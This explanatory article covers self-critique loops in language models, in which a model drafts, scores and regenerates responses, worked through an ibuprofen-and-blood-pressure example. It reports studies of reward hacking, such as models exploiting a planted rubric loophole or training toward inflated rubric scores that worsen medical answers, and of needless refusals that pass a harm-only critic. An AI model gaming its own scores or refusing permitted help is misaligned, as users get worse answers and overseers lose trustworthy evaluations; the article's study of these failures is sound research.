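# Self-critique loops in language models: drafting, scoring and regenerating until a standard is met

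## What a self-critique loop is

A self-critique loop is a procedure in which a language model drafts a response, scores its own draft, and writes another if the score is too low. The score is meant to measure how well the draft meets a standard the designers have chosen, such as harmlessness or honesty. The model usually produces it in response to a second prompt that asks for a judgment of the draft, and in that role the model is called the critic. When a draft reaches the pass mark, the loop stops and the user sees that draft. Much of the method's appeal is that no person has to read the drafts and the simplest versions need no training. But because the same model writes and scores the drafts, a passing score may not show that the response meets the standard.

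Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The designers' standard is that the assistant should answer accurately, warn of real danger and not refuse needlessly. The rest of the loop is designed to produce a response that meets this standard.

### Samples and scores

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a large language model as a neural network that reads text and gives each possible next word a probability. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a response, a program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the same question leads to the same answer. Most assistants instead use sampling, in which the program draws the next token at random and likelier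 tokens come up more often.

A lecture from the University of Washington shows the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with the capital of France. Unrestricted sampling can wander off into "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the likeliest tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability, continues with a remark about architecture. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draws are. If $s(w)$ is the model's raw score for token $w$, then

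$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$, but 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 0.5$.

Small differences between samples grow because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. An answer that happens to begin with "Yes" will tend to support that answer, while one that begins with "It depends" will tend to list conditions. A loop needs this variety because, if it gave a greedy decoder the same question and changed nothing else, the decoder would produce the rejected draft again.

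The score is a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, a number that is higher for better responses. It is hard to write a formula for this number when the goal is something like "be helpful without doing harm". In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attributed the difficulty to users understanding their own aims only implicitly, and proposed learning the reward from interaction with them. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that human preferences have several dimensions and that a scalar reward reduces them to one, so information is lost however the reward is obtained. For example, an ibuprofen answer that is accurate but vague and another that is clear but slightly wrong could both score 6 out of 10.

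### The loop in eight lines

```
1  draft ← generate(question)
2  for round = 1, 2, ..., N:
3      score, critique ← judge(question, draft, standard)
4      if score ≥ pass_mark:
5          return draft                  # accepted
6      if round < N:
7          draft ← regenerate(question, draft, critique)
8  return fallback                       # budget spent, nothing passed
```

Whoever builds this makes four choices.

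- The score (line 3). It can be a bare number, a yes or no, or something richer. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained a critic that returns a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer.
- The pass mark (line 4). A badly chosen one can switch the loop off. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection*, tried pass marks from 0.6 to 0.9 on a model's stated confidence in its answer, and every one of them ended the loop at the first draft.
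- The way of regenerating (line 7). Resampling draws a fresh draft that does not depend on the rejected one. Revision rewrites the rejected draft in the light of the critique. Rewinding goes back to an earlier point inside the draft and continues differently from there.
- The stopping rule (lines 2 and 8), which covers both how many rounds to pay for and what to do when they run out. The fallback might be the best-scoring draft, a refusal, or a referral to a person.

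In Yu and colleagues' algorithm, the loop stops early if the critic returns "CONFIRMED". Otherwise, it runs to its maximum depth and returns the last revision, which the critic never checks. Two answers from the same loop can therefore look alike to the user even though only one has passed a check. An auditor would want the loop to record whether each answer was confirmed or returned at maximum depth.

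*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) frames the same loop as a decision problem: the score lies between 0 and 1, each round has a cost $c > 0$, there are at most $N$ rounds, and a policy uses the current score to decide whether to run another. This is a clear way to think about budgets, but it treats the score as the goal, and in a self-critique loop the score may not reflect the quality of the draft.

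### The ibuprofen question, twice

In a self-critique loop, the first draft might read: "Yes. You can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, and most adults can take the normal dose safely. Take it with food." The critic gives it 3 out of 10, below the pass mark of 8, and writes: "The draft says yes without asking which tablets the person takes, and some tablets interact with ibuprofen. It gives no warning and does not mention a pharmacist."

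The second draft reads: "Check with a pharmacist or doctor first, because it depends on your tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The combination to avoid is ibuprofen with both a water tablet and a medicine whose name ends in -pril or -sartan, since the three together can damage your kidneys. Ask whether paracetamol would suit you better." The critic gives it 9, and the loop returns it.

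In this case the higher score comes with a real improvement. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* advises people on blood pressure medicines to tell their doctor before they start ibuprofen. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from New Zealand, warns that the three-way combination known as the "triple whammy" can harm the kidneys. It adds that other blood pressure medicines, such as beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, may be less risky for the kidneys but still require great caution. In a training dialogue from CHSS eLearning's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, a pharmacist refuses a customer ibuprofen because it might raise her blood pressure, and suggests paracetamol instead.

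Even so, careful people would not agree on every line of a draft. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* associates ibuprofen with a systolic reading 3 mmHg higher than naproxen, a similar painkiller. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* cites a meta-analysis in which naproxen had one of the largest effects and ibuprofen's was negligible. True quality, meaning how well a draft actually meets the standard, can be unclear in borderline cases even before a critic judges the draft.

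The loop could also have failed while appearing to succeed. Suppose the second draft had been "I can't give medical advice. Please see your doctor." A critic prompted to check only for harm would probably pass it, and the person would leave without hearing about the kidneys.

### Internal rewards and outside checks

An internal reward is a score that the loop computes from the model's own judgments, probabilities or internal activations. An outside check uses something other than the model, such as a unit test that runs the code, a proof checker that tests the proof, or a program that compares the answer with a key. Huang and Zhou (2026) treat the two as different designs in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Their "Generator-Critic" stops based on a subjective judgment of quality, while their "Self-Heal Loop" continues until the output passes an external verifier.

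A sound outside check can be enough to show that an output meets the standard. For example, when a proof checker accepts a model's proof, nobody has to rely on the model's own evaluation, because the checker has tested each step.

Some working systems mix the two. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating question-answering systems in businesses, has a language model critique each intermediate product against a rubric, but the critique only guides the repair. A deterministic validator decides whether the product passes. This seems like the right division of labour wherever a validator exists.

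The ibuprofen question has no obvious validator. A program could look up interactions, but the result would depend on where it looked. The NHS's *Taking perindopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen as something to tell the doctor about. The NHS's *Amlodipine*, on another blood pressure medicine, leaves ibuprofen off its list of medicines that may not mix well, though it includes a general request to mention anything else the patient takes. The NHS guidance on ibuprofen covers blood pressure medicines as a whole, so looking up amlodipine and looking up ibuprofen could give opposite results for the same combination. No lookup would show whether the answer was a needless refusal or made the warning hard to find.

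### Loops that answer and loops that train

Some loops run while the model is answering. The model's weights stay fixed, the user waits a little longer, and a mistake by the critic spoils one response. Other loops run beforehand, and developers train the model on the output. In a simple recipe from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the model answers a prompt, scores its own answer from 0 to 5, and then trains on the scored examples. Any mistakes by the critic become part of the training data and can affect the model's answers to questions that were never in the loop.

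Both uses developed between June 2022 and September 2023. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared how well a model generates answers, tells good ones from bad, and writes critiques of them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (December 2022) had a model judge responses against written principles and used the results for training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Self-Refine (2023) with turning that idea into the general pattern of critique and revision. *RAIN* (2023) then had the model score its draft while writing it, so that it could back up partway through a response.

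### Is judging easier than producing?

A self-critique loop may help a model improve answers it can't reliably get right on the first try. The usual explanation is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this to search, because a writer has to find a good response among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge has only one to look at. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle takes many attempts to solve but only moments to check. A writer with a reliable judge can find a good response, slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting with an approximate judge raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good response.

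Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the question covers only problems that are easy to check by definition. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. A program that halts can be written in one line, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wei gives more everyday examples: checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli that would take years to test. An answer key or a good set of test cases can make checking easier, but a purely internal reward comes with neither.

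The evidence for language models is mixed. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they asked it to check a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a single draft and check would produce an accepted right answer 40% of the time and an accepted wrong one 6% of the time. About 87% of accepted answers would then be right, up from 50%, even though the model had no new information. That estimate is probably too high, because the experimenters had altered the scores to make them wrong. A model already gives a high probability to its own wrong answers, so a critic built from the same model may well miss more of them.

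Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained smaller open models on an updated fact, the models began producing the new answer but still confirmed the old one. If the guidance on a medicine changed, a critic with this weakness could pass drafts with either the old or the new advice.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models judge their own multiple-choice answers, and measured how often a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. On hard reasoning questions, self-checking scored 0.886 for the best model, against 0.555 for a baseline that used the probability of the answer. On questions built around common misconceptions, one model's self-checking scored 0.363, worse than guessing. Learning to solve problems also does not necessarily make a model better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues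 (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, and its accuracy at judging solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training the same model to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 65.7%. These small models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact figures matter less than how much they vary with the type of question and the training.

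One of the most persuasive examples assumes that someone has already pointed out the flaw. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues, surely correctly, that deciding whether a possible bug in a program is real is much easier than finding it. In a self-critique loop, the critic has to find the flaw itself, and some flaws are harder to find than others. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates judging an item in front of the model from listing everything that ought to be there, and argues that the exhaustive list is the hard part. If a draft needlessly refuses the ibuprofen question, the critic can read the refusal in the text. To notice a missing warning about kidneys, it has to rely on what the model learned in training. If the model never learned about that risk, the loop can pass a first draft that lacks the warning.

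## Turning an alignment standard into criteria a critic can score

Turning a standard into criteria a critic can score mostly means replacing broad questions with narrow ones. To answer "Is the draft harmless and helpful?", the critic has to work out what could go wrong, how serious that would be, and how much help would justify the risk. It can answer "Does the draft warn against taking ibuprofen with both a water tablet and a -pril or -sartan medicine?" just by reading the draft. If the critic never learned that this combination can harm the kidneys, the designers can write the risk into its prompt. Researchers call the resulting list of criteria, with any weights attached, a rubric.

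### Yes or no, or a number

The simplest format is a yes/no question. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into statements such as "contains a short apology" and "expresses an inability to comply", and had a model judge whether each was true of a response. They had observed that models judge single, specific statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Refusing raises a draft's score when the policy calls for a refusal and lowers it when the assistant should comply. A model trained on these rewards scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, while one trained on human feedback scored 91.7 and refused more safe requests. Even narrow questions need a capable critic, since the smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%.

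*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research assistants, reports that agreement between human and model graders rose by about 20 percentage points when they could no longer give partial credit. Much of that gain may come from having fewer options, because if the answers are evenly spread, a grader who guesses at random scores about 0.5 on the benchmark's agreement measure with two options and about 0.33 with three. Yes-or-no grading also doesn't distinguish a draft that nearly meets a criterion from one that ignores it, which matters if the loop runs out of rounds and has to return the best of several failed drafts.

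A numerical scale keeps that difference, but its range can affect the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two match exactly. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The type of task mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.891 for moral choices but 0.517 for open-ended answers. The 0–10 scale did best on open-ended answers, at 0.570, but with only 25 items per task, that reversal could be noise.

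The wording of the question probably deserves more attention than the number of points on the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to steady a judge's scores, while expanding the scale from three points to five helped modestly and expanding it to seven gave no consistent gain.

A checklist combines several questions, as in the benchmark RefineBench. If the same checklist applies to every request, an auditor can compare scores across requests and see which item a draft failed. But a general item such as "warns of real danger" leaves the critic to identify the danger, and it is irrelevant to some requests, such as one for a birthday poem.

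### Criteria chosen for each request

The alternative is to let a model choose the criteria. In the method of Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, a judge reads the request and picks two to five criteria from a list of 14, which includes factuality, safety, conciseness and empathy. It can also propose new ones. It then scores the response from 1 to 5 on each, and the reward is the plain average. If $C_q$ is the set of criteria chosen for request $q$, and $s_c(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on criterion $c$, then

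$$R(y) = \frac{1}{|C_q|}\sum_{c \in C_q} s_c(y)$$

An optimiser model uses these scores and the judge's comments to improve the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every request. A similar search improves the example answers that go with the prompt. The loop therefore runs once for each assistant and does not revise individual answers. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the optimiser, so this is self-critique only in a loose sense.

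On a benchmark scored from 1 to 5, the method raised a base version of Mistral 7B from 2.10 to 4.06. The developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt. Applying the method to that tuned version also gave 4.06, but the average fell to as low as 3.86 when Singla and colleagues replaced the chosen criteria with a fixed list of six. The fixed list was a fairly demanding comparison because it contained the same six aspects that the benchmark grades. However, another version of GPT-4 Turbo did the grading, so some of the gain may come from producing the kinds of answers that model scores highly. All the methods already scored high on safety, so the results provide little evidence about whether choosing criteria per request makes answers safer.

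CriticGen, the trained critic from Du and colleagues, writes its criteria after reading both the question and the answer. One model produces about eight criteria, each with a description of what the scores from 0 to 5 mean for that answer. Another model then takes one criterion at a time, scores the answer, explains the score and revises the answer. For the first ibuprofen draft, this second model might give a 1, explain that the draft never mentions the kidneys, suggest a sentence naming the combination to avoid, and then write a new draft that includes the sentence.

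Human raters compared CriticGen's criteria with a fixed list of nine on 240 question–answer pairs. On a five-point scale, they rated CriticGen's criteria 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for covering the answer's important failings, against 3.33 and 4.03 for the fixed list. The rewrites improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% unchanged and made 6.7% worse. A smaller version of the model improved 73.5% of answers, but only 60.5% without the reasons and 61.6% without the suggested edits. Training on rewrites alone gave 62.4%, so the reasons and suggested edits seem to have helped only when used together.

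Some models without this training did about as well on at least one measure. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.8% of answers, and Qwen2.5 32B worsened only 4.3% of answers. GPT-5 both wrote CriticGen's training examples and judged the rewrites. It judged each rewrite only on the criterion that rewrite was meant to address, so one that added the kidney warning but dropped the advice about paracetamol would count as an improvement.

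If the critic writes a new rubric for each draft, a score may rise from 3 to 4 because the rubric got easier. Writing the criteria before the first draft and keeping them unchanged avoids this, but it misses criteria that only a particular mistake would suggest. With either approach, a model is unlikely to write a criterion about a fact it doesn't know.

### Combining the criteria

The loop has to combine several scores into one verdict. The default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), is to add or average them, with weights if some criteria matter more. Even with equal weights, some criteria can affect the result more than others. If a critic scores accuracy as either 1 or 5 but clarity as either 3 or 4, accuracy can change the total by four times as much as clarity can.

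Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has four equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, and the pass mark is 4. The loop has three drafts to consider:

- The short yes: "Many people take both. Use the lowest dose that works, for as few days as possible, with food."
- The full answer, which is the second draft from the previous section, with the kidney warning and the suggestion of paracetamol.
- The refusal: "I can't advise on this. Some painkillers are dangerous with blood pressure tablets, so please see your doctor."

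All the scores in this table are invented.

| Draft | Accurate | Warns of danger | No needless refusal | Clear | Average | Average at least 4? | Every score at least 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short yes | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | Pass | Fail |
| Full answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 | Pass | Fail |
| Refusal | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.75 | Fail | Fail |

The short yes passes when its scores are averaged because it reads well and contains nothing false, but it could lead someone on the wrong pair of tablets to damage their kidneys. Doubling the weight of the warning lowers the average to 3.4. Adding three easy criteria, such as politeness, correct spelling and a mention of food, would undo that fix by bringing the average back to 4 if the draft scored 5 on each.

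Requiring a score of at least 4 on every criterion rejects the short yes, but it also rejects the full answer, which most careful people would accept. Adding more criteria makes good drafts more likely to be rejected. If a critic correctly passes a good draft on each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the draft passes all of them 81% of the time with four criteria and 60% of the time with ten.

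The refusal fails under both rules, but only because of the criterion against needless refusal. Without that criterion, it averages 4.67, compared with 4.33 for the full answer, and is the only draft to score at least 4 on every remaining criterion. A loop that kept the draft with the highest average would then return the refusal, and so would a loop that required a passing score on every criterion.

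A sensible compromise is to make some criteria mandatory and average the rest. *CARE* (2026) does this with a veto that sets the weighted score to zero if the response breaks any hard constraint. In the ibuprofen example, the designers could require at least 4 for accuracy, warning and not refusing, and let clarity count only towards the average. The full answer would then pass and the other two drafts would fail.

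*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a smoother rule that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful refusal gets close to zero. A refusal that explains itself and offers good alternatives can still score well.

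*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generates criteria with a prompt that defines an essential item as one whose omission "invalidates the response". If the verdicts are then combined in a weighted sum, omitting an essential item only lowers the score, so the label does not make the item mandatory.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage a weighted sum of criteria can do when developers train a model on the score. A small model trained this way improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on medical rubrics. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote, a model applied, and training did not use. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The researchers then kept the rubric's wording but grouped its criteria so that a group counted only if every criterion in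 it was met. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, whereas making the answers 42% shorter barely helped.

Putting the criteria into a single all-or-nothing group did slightly better on the doctors' criteria, at 36.9, but seems to have given the model less to learn from. In about two thirds of cases, all the responses to a prompt got the same reward. A self-critique loop has a similar problem if the critic returns one "fail" for the whole rubric, so the critic should also report which items failed.

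The most useful part of the study for someone building a loop may be a test that needs no training. The researchers edited answers and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The equivalent test here is to delete the kidney warning from a good ibuprofen answer and check that the answer no longer passes.

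*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found, by contrast, that changing the weighting and grouping did not consistently improve results once the individual judgments had been made. The findings may differ because this study combined a fixed set of judgments, whereas training pushes a model towards whatever the reward scores too highly. A loop that makes a few attempts at each answer is somewhere between these two cases.

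### When the rubric itself is wrong

A good combining rule cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tested whether a model could repair such a rubric while answering. The model writes a response to suit the rubric, critiques it against the same rubric, revises the rubric in light of the response and critique, and then responds again under the revised version. To create flawed rubrics for creative writing, Gallego added mock code under which any text containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant", would receive the maximum score.

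Across five models, 59% of the first responses contained the planted word, compared with 3.2% after the repair. Writing quality held steady or improved. Simply telling the models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%. In a small test with two coding agents, the repair reduced use of a planted formatting trick from 69% to zero.

These results probably make the repair look easier than it is. The opening prompt instructed the models to maximise their score, so they were arguably just following instructions when they used the word. In the published example, the planted code also came with an instruction not to release it, and the repair prompt called for a rubric that other models could use. A model could have left the code out to follow that instruction, without recognising a loophole. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws can be subtler than planted ones. For example, if a rubric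 is flawed because it doesn't require a kidney warning, there is no suspicious text to delete.

Omissions like that can lead even a strong critic to reward worse answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports training a small model on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak or a strong model judging which criteria each answer met. The strong judge gave far less undeserved credit. Three frontier models then compared answers from the original model and the one trained with the strong judge. On the medical questions, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

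This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the loss to adding up the scores, but regrouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of it, so missing criteria could also account for much of the loss.

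Some newer methods repair a rubric by studying the answers it scored wrongly. *PReMISE* (2026) edits criteria that have let bad answers through, for instance by capping a score or adding a rule that strengths elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses an independent referee that has never seen the rubric. When the referee prefers the answer that the rubric ranked lower, a model proposes new criteria, and the method keeps only those that rank the two answers as the referee did. It favours criteria that require the missing knowledge, because an answer can avoid one banned phrasing by using another bad one. If a pharmacist acted as the referee and preferred the full ibuprofen answer to the short yes, the new criterion could name the kidney risk, and the critic could then check for it even if the model had never learned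 about it.

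## Obtaining the reward from the model itself

Once the criteria are written, each draft must be given a numerical score. The score can come from prompting the model for it, or from a calculation on the probabilities and activations that the model produces while reading and writing. The six main methods differ in how much compute they use and what access to the model they require, and some mostly measure how ordinary a draft sounds.

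### A verdict or a number

The simplest method is to prompt the critic for a verdict, which works with any model that returns text. It requires one extra call per draft, and that call is longer if the critic reasons before answering.

A model's bare numerical rating can be a crude measure of quality. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rate responses from 1 to 10, and used the ratings to pick the better response in each pair. The picks were correct 44.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs came from the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), in which one response is good and the other has a factual error, a wrong solution or a safety failure. Ties probably explain the low figure. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the good response scores strictly higher, and a critic limited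 to whole numbers will often give both the same score. Accuracy on pairs of computer programs was 15.5%, which is hard to explain without ties. In a loop, if scores cluster at 7 and 8, raising the pass mark by one point could reject most drafts.

Judges also tend to favour an option because of where it appears. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this position bias among the known weaknesses of AI feedback. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and average the results. Suppose the critic chooses between "(A) meets the standard" and "(B) fails the standard", and gives A a probability of 0.80. After the swap, "meets the standard" is option B and gets 0.60, so the average is 0.70. If the critic simply adds 0.10 to whichever option is labelled A, averaging removes that bias exactly. If the loop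 can see only the printed letter and the critic answers A both times, the two answers contradict each other and the loop has no usable verdict. Swapping doubles the number of calls to the critic, and it does not correct a critic that approves too readily under either labelling.

### The probability of a verdict

A critic that prints "Yes" may have given that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If the loop has access to token probabilities, it can use them as the score. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the draft and $P$ for a prompt such as "Does this draft meet the standard?",

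$$r(x,y) = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,P)}{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,P)+\pi(\text{No}\mid x,y,P)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. The division matters because some probability goes to other tokens. If "Yes" gets 0.63 and "No" gets 0.07, the score is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. On the same benchmark and with the same small model, Li and colleagues got 64.6% from the probability of "Yes", about 20 points more than from the 1-to-10 rating.

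A loop that has access only to text can estimate this probability by asking the model repeatedly and counting the votes. With $m$ independent votes, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, so for a true probability of 0.7 it is about 0.14 with ten votes and 0.05 with a hundred. Voting is also useful when the critic reasons first, because each vote can follow a different line of reasoning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles and critiques, votes over several samples and filters them with a further reward.

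More votes make the score steadier, but they can't correct a mistake that the critic usually makes. If the critic passes the short yes to the ibuprofen question 80% of the time, the average of many votes settles at 0.8. Taking the majority of nine votes is worse, because it would pass that draft 98% of the time.

### Confidence

The loop can also ask the model how likely its own answer is to be right, and use the stated figure $c$ as the reward. This is cheap because the model can add the figure to the end of its draft. For the figure to work as a probability it has to be calibrated:

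$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c=p)=p$$

A model should be right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models are right much less often than that. It attributes this overconfidence partly to benchmarks and reward models that give no credit for "I don't know".

If a score of 90% reliably meant 60%, the designers could easily fix the calibration by relabelling the scale. But if the model gives nearly every draft 90%, relabelling can't separate the good drafts from the bad. Such uniformly high scores may be why Yu and colleagues' loop accepted the first draft at every pass mark they tried.

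Some methods measure confidence without asking for it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas. One, which they call token-level entropy, rewards the model for low entropy, meaning little spread in its next-token probabilities. For a draft of $T$ tokens,

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

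where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the model is choosing between two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33; at 0.5 each, it is 0.69. A related measure, self-certainty, rewards distance from a uniform distribution, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) treats both as versions of one general formula.

All of these rewards favor certainty about the next word, which may have little to do with whether the answer is correct. A model can split its probability between "Ask" and "Check" as the first word of a good answer, yet assign high probability to every word of a false one. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the value of such a reward depends on a statistical relationship between confidence and correctness. He et al. found that training on these rewards amplifies the model's existing preferences,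 so it helps only if the model was already more confident in correct answers.

Agreement between drafts is another sign of confidence. The loop samples several answers and rewards the most common one. He and colleagues note that this suits mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare, but that many general tasks have no good rule for counting votes. Ten answers to the ibuprofen question would all be worded differently, so the loop would need a way to group them by meaning before it could count them.

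### The implicit reward

Many developers train models on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, because the trained model itself defines a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model assigns to the whole draft, which is the product of its token probabilities. The reference probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, usually comes from a copy saved before preference training. Dividing by it removes the probability the draft already had because its wording is common. The logarithm makes the score zero where training changed nothing, and turns the product over tokens into a sum. The positive constant $\lambda$ only scales the scores, so it doesn't affect which draft ranks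 highest.

The formula comes from the mathematics of training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best solution to that problem is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the implicit reward plus $\lambda \log Z(x)$. This extra term depends only on the question, so it drops out when the loop compares drafts of one answer. It doesn't drop out when the loop applies a single pass mark to every question. A score of 1.5 could be good for a question about ibuprofen and poor for one about tax. This makes the implicit reward better suited to choosing among drafts than to deciding when to stop.

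A score takes only a few multiplications by hand. Take two three-token openings, with $\lambda = 1$ and invented probabilities:

| Opening | Trained model | Reference model | $\log \pi$ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes you can" | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54 | −1.31 | log(0.27 / 0.54) = −0.69 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.018 | −2.41 | log(0.09 / 0.018) = 1.61 |

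The trained model is still three times as likely to open with "Yes you can" as with "Ask a pharmacist". But preference training halved the probability of the first opening and multiplied the probability of the second by five, so the implicit reward favours "Ask a pharmacist".

Very unlikely tokens can distort the ratio. If training raises a junk token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, far above anything in the table, even though neither model is likely to write it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by multiplying each token's log-ratio by the average of its probabilities before and after training. On that measure the junk token scores almost zero, while "Ask", which rose from 0.05 to 0.2, scores 0.17.

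They also used the measure to compare two families of open models, Llama and Gemma. Any two models define a reward for turning one into the other. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. A similar difference appeared in ordinary reward models that were built from the two families and trained on the same preference data, so a reward can reflect values that nobody wrote into the standard.

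### Why implicit rewards generalise badly

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a small linear layer on top of the language model to turn its internal representation of the question and response into a score. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same pairs with the same objective, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

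In the simplest experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit ones ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that made them favor the rejected responses.

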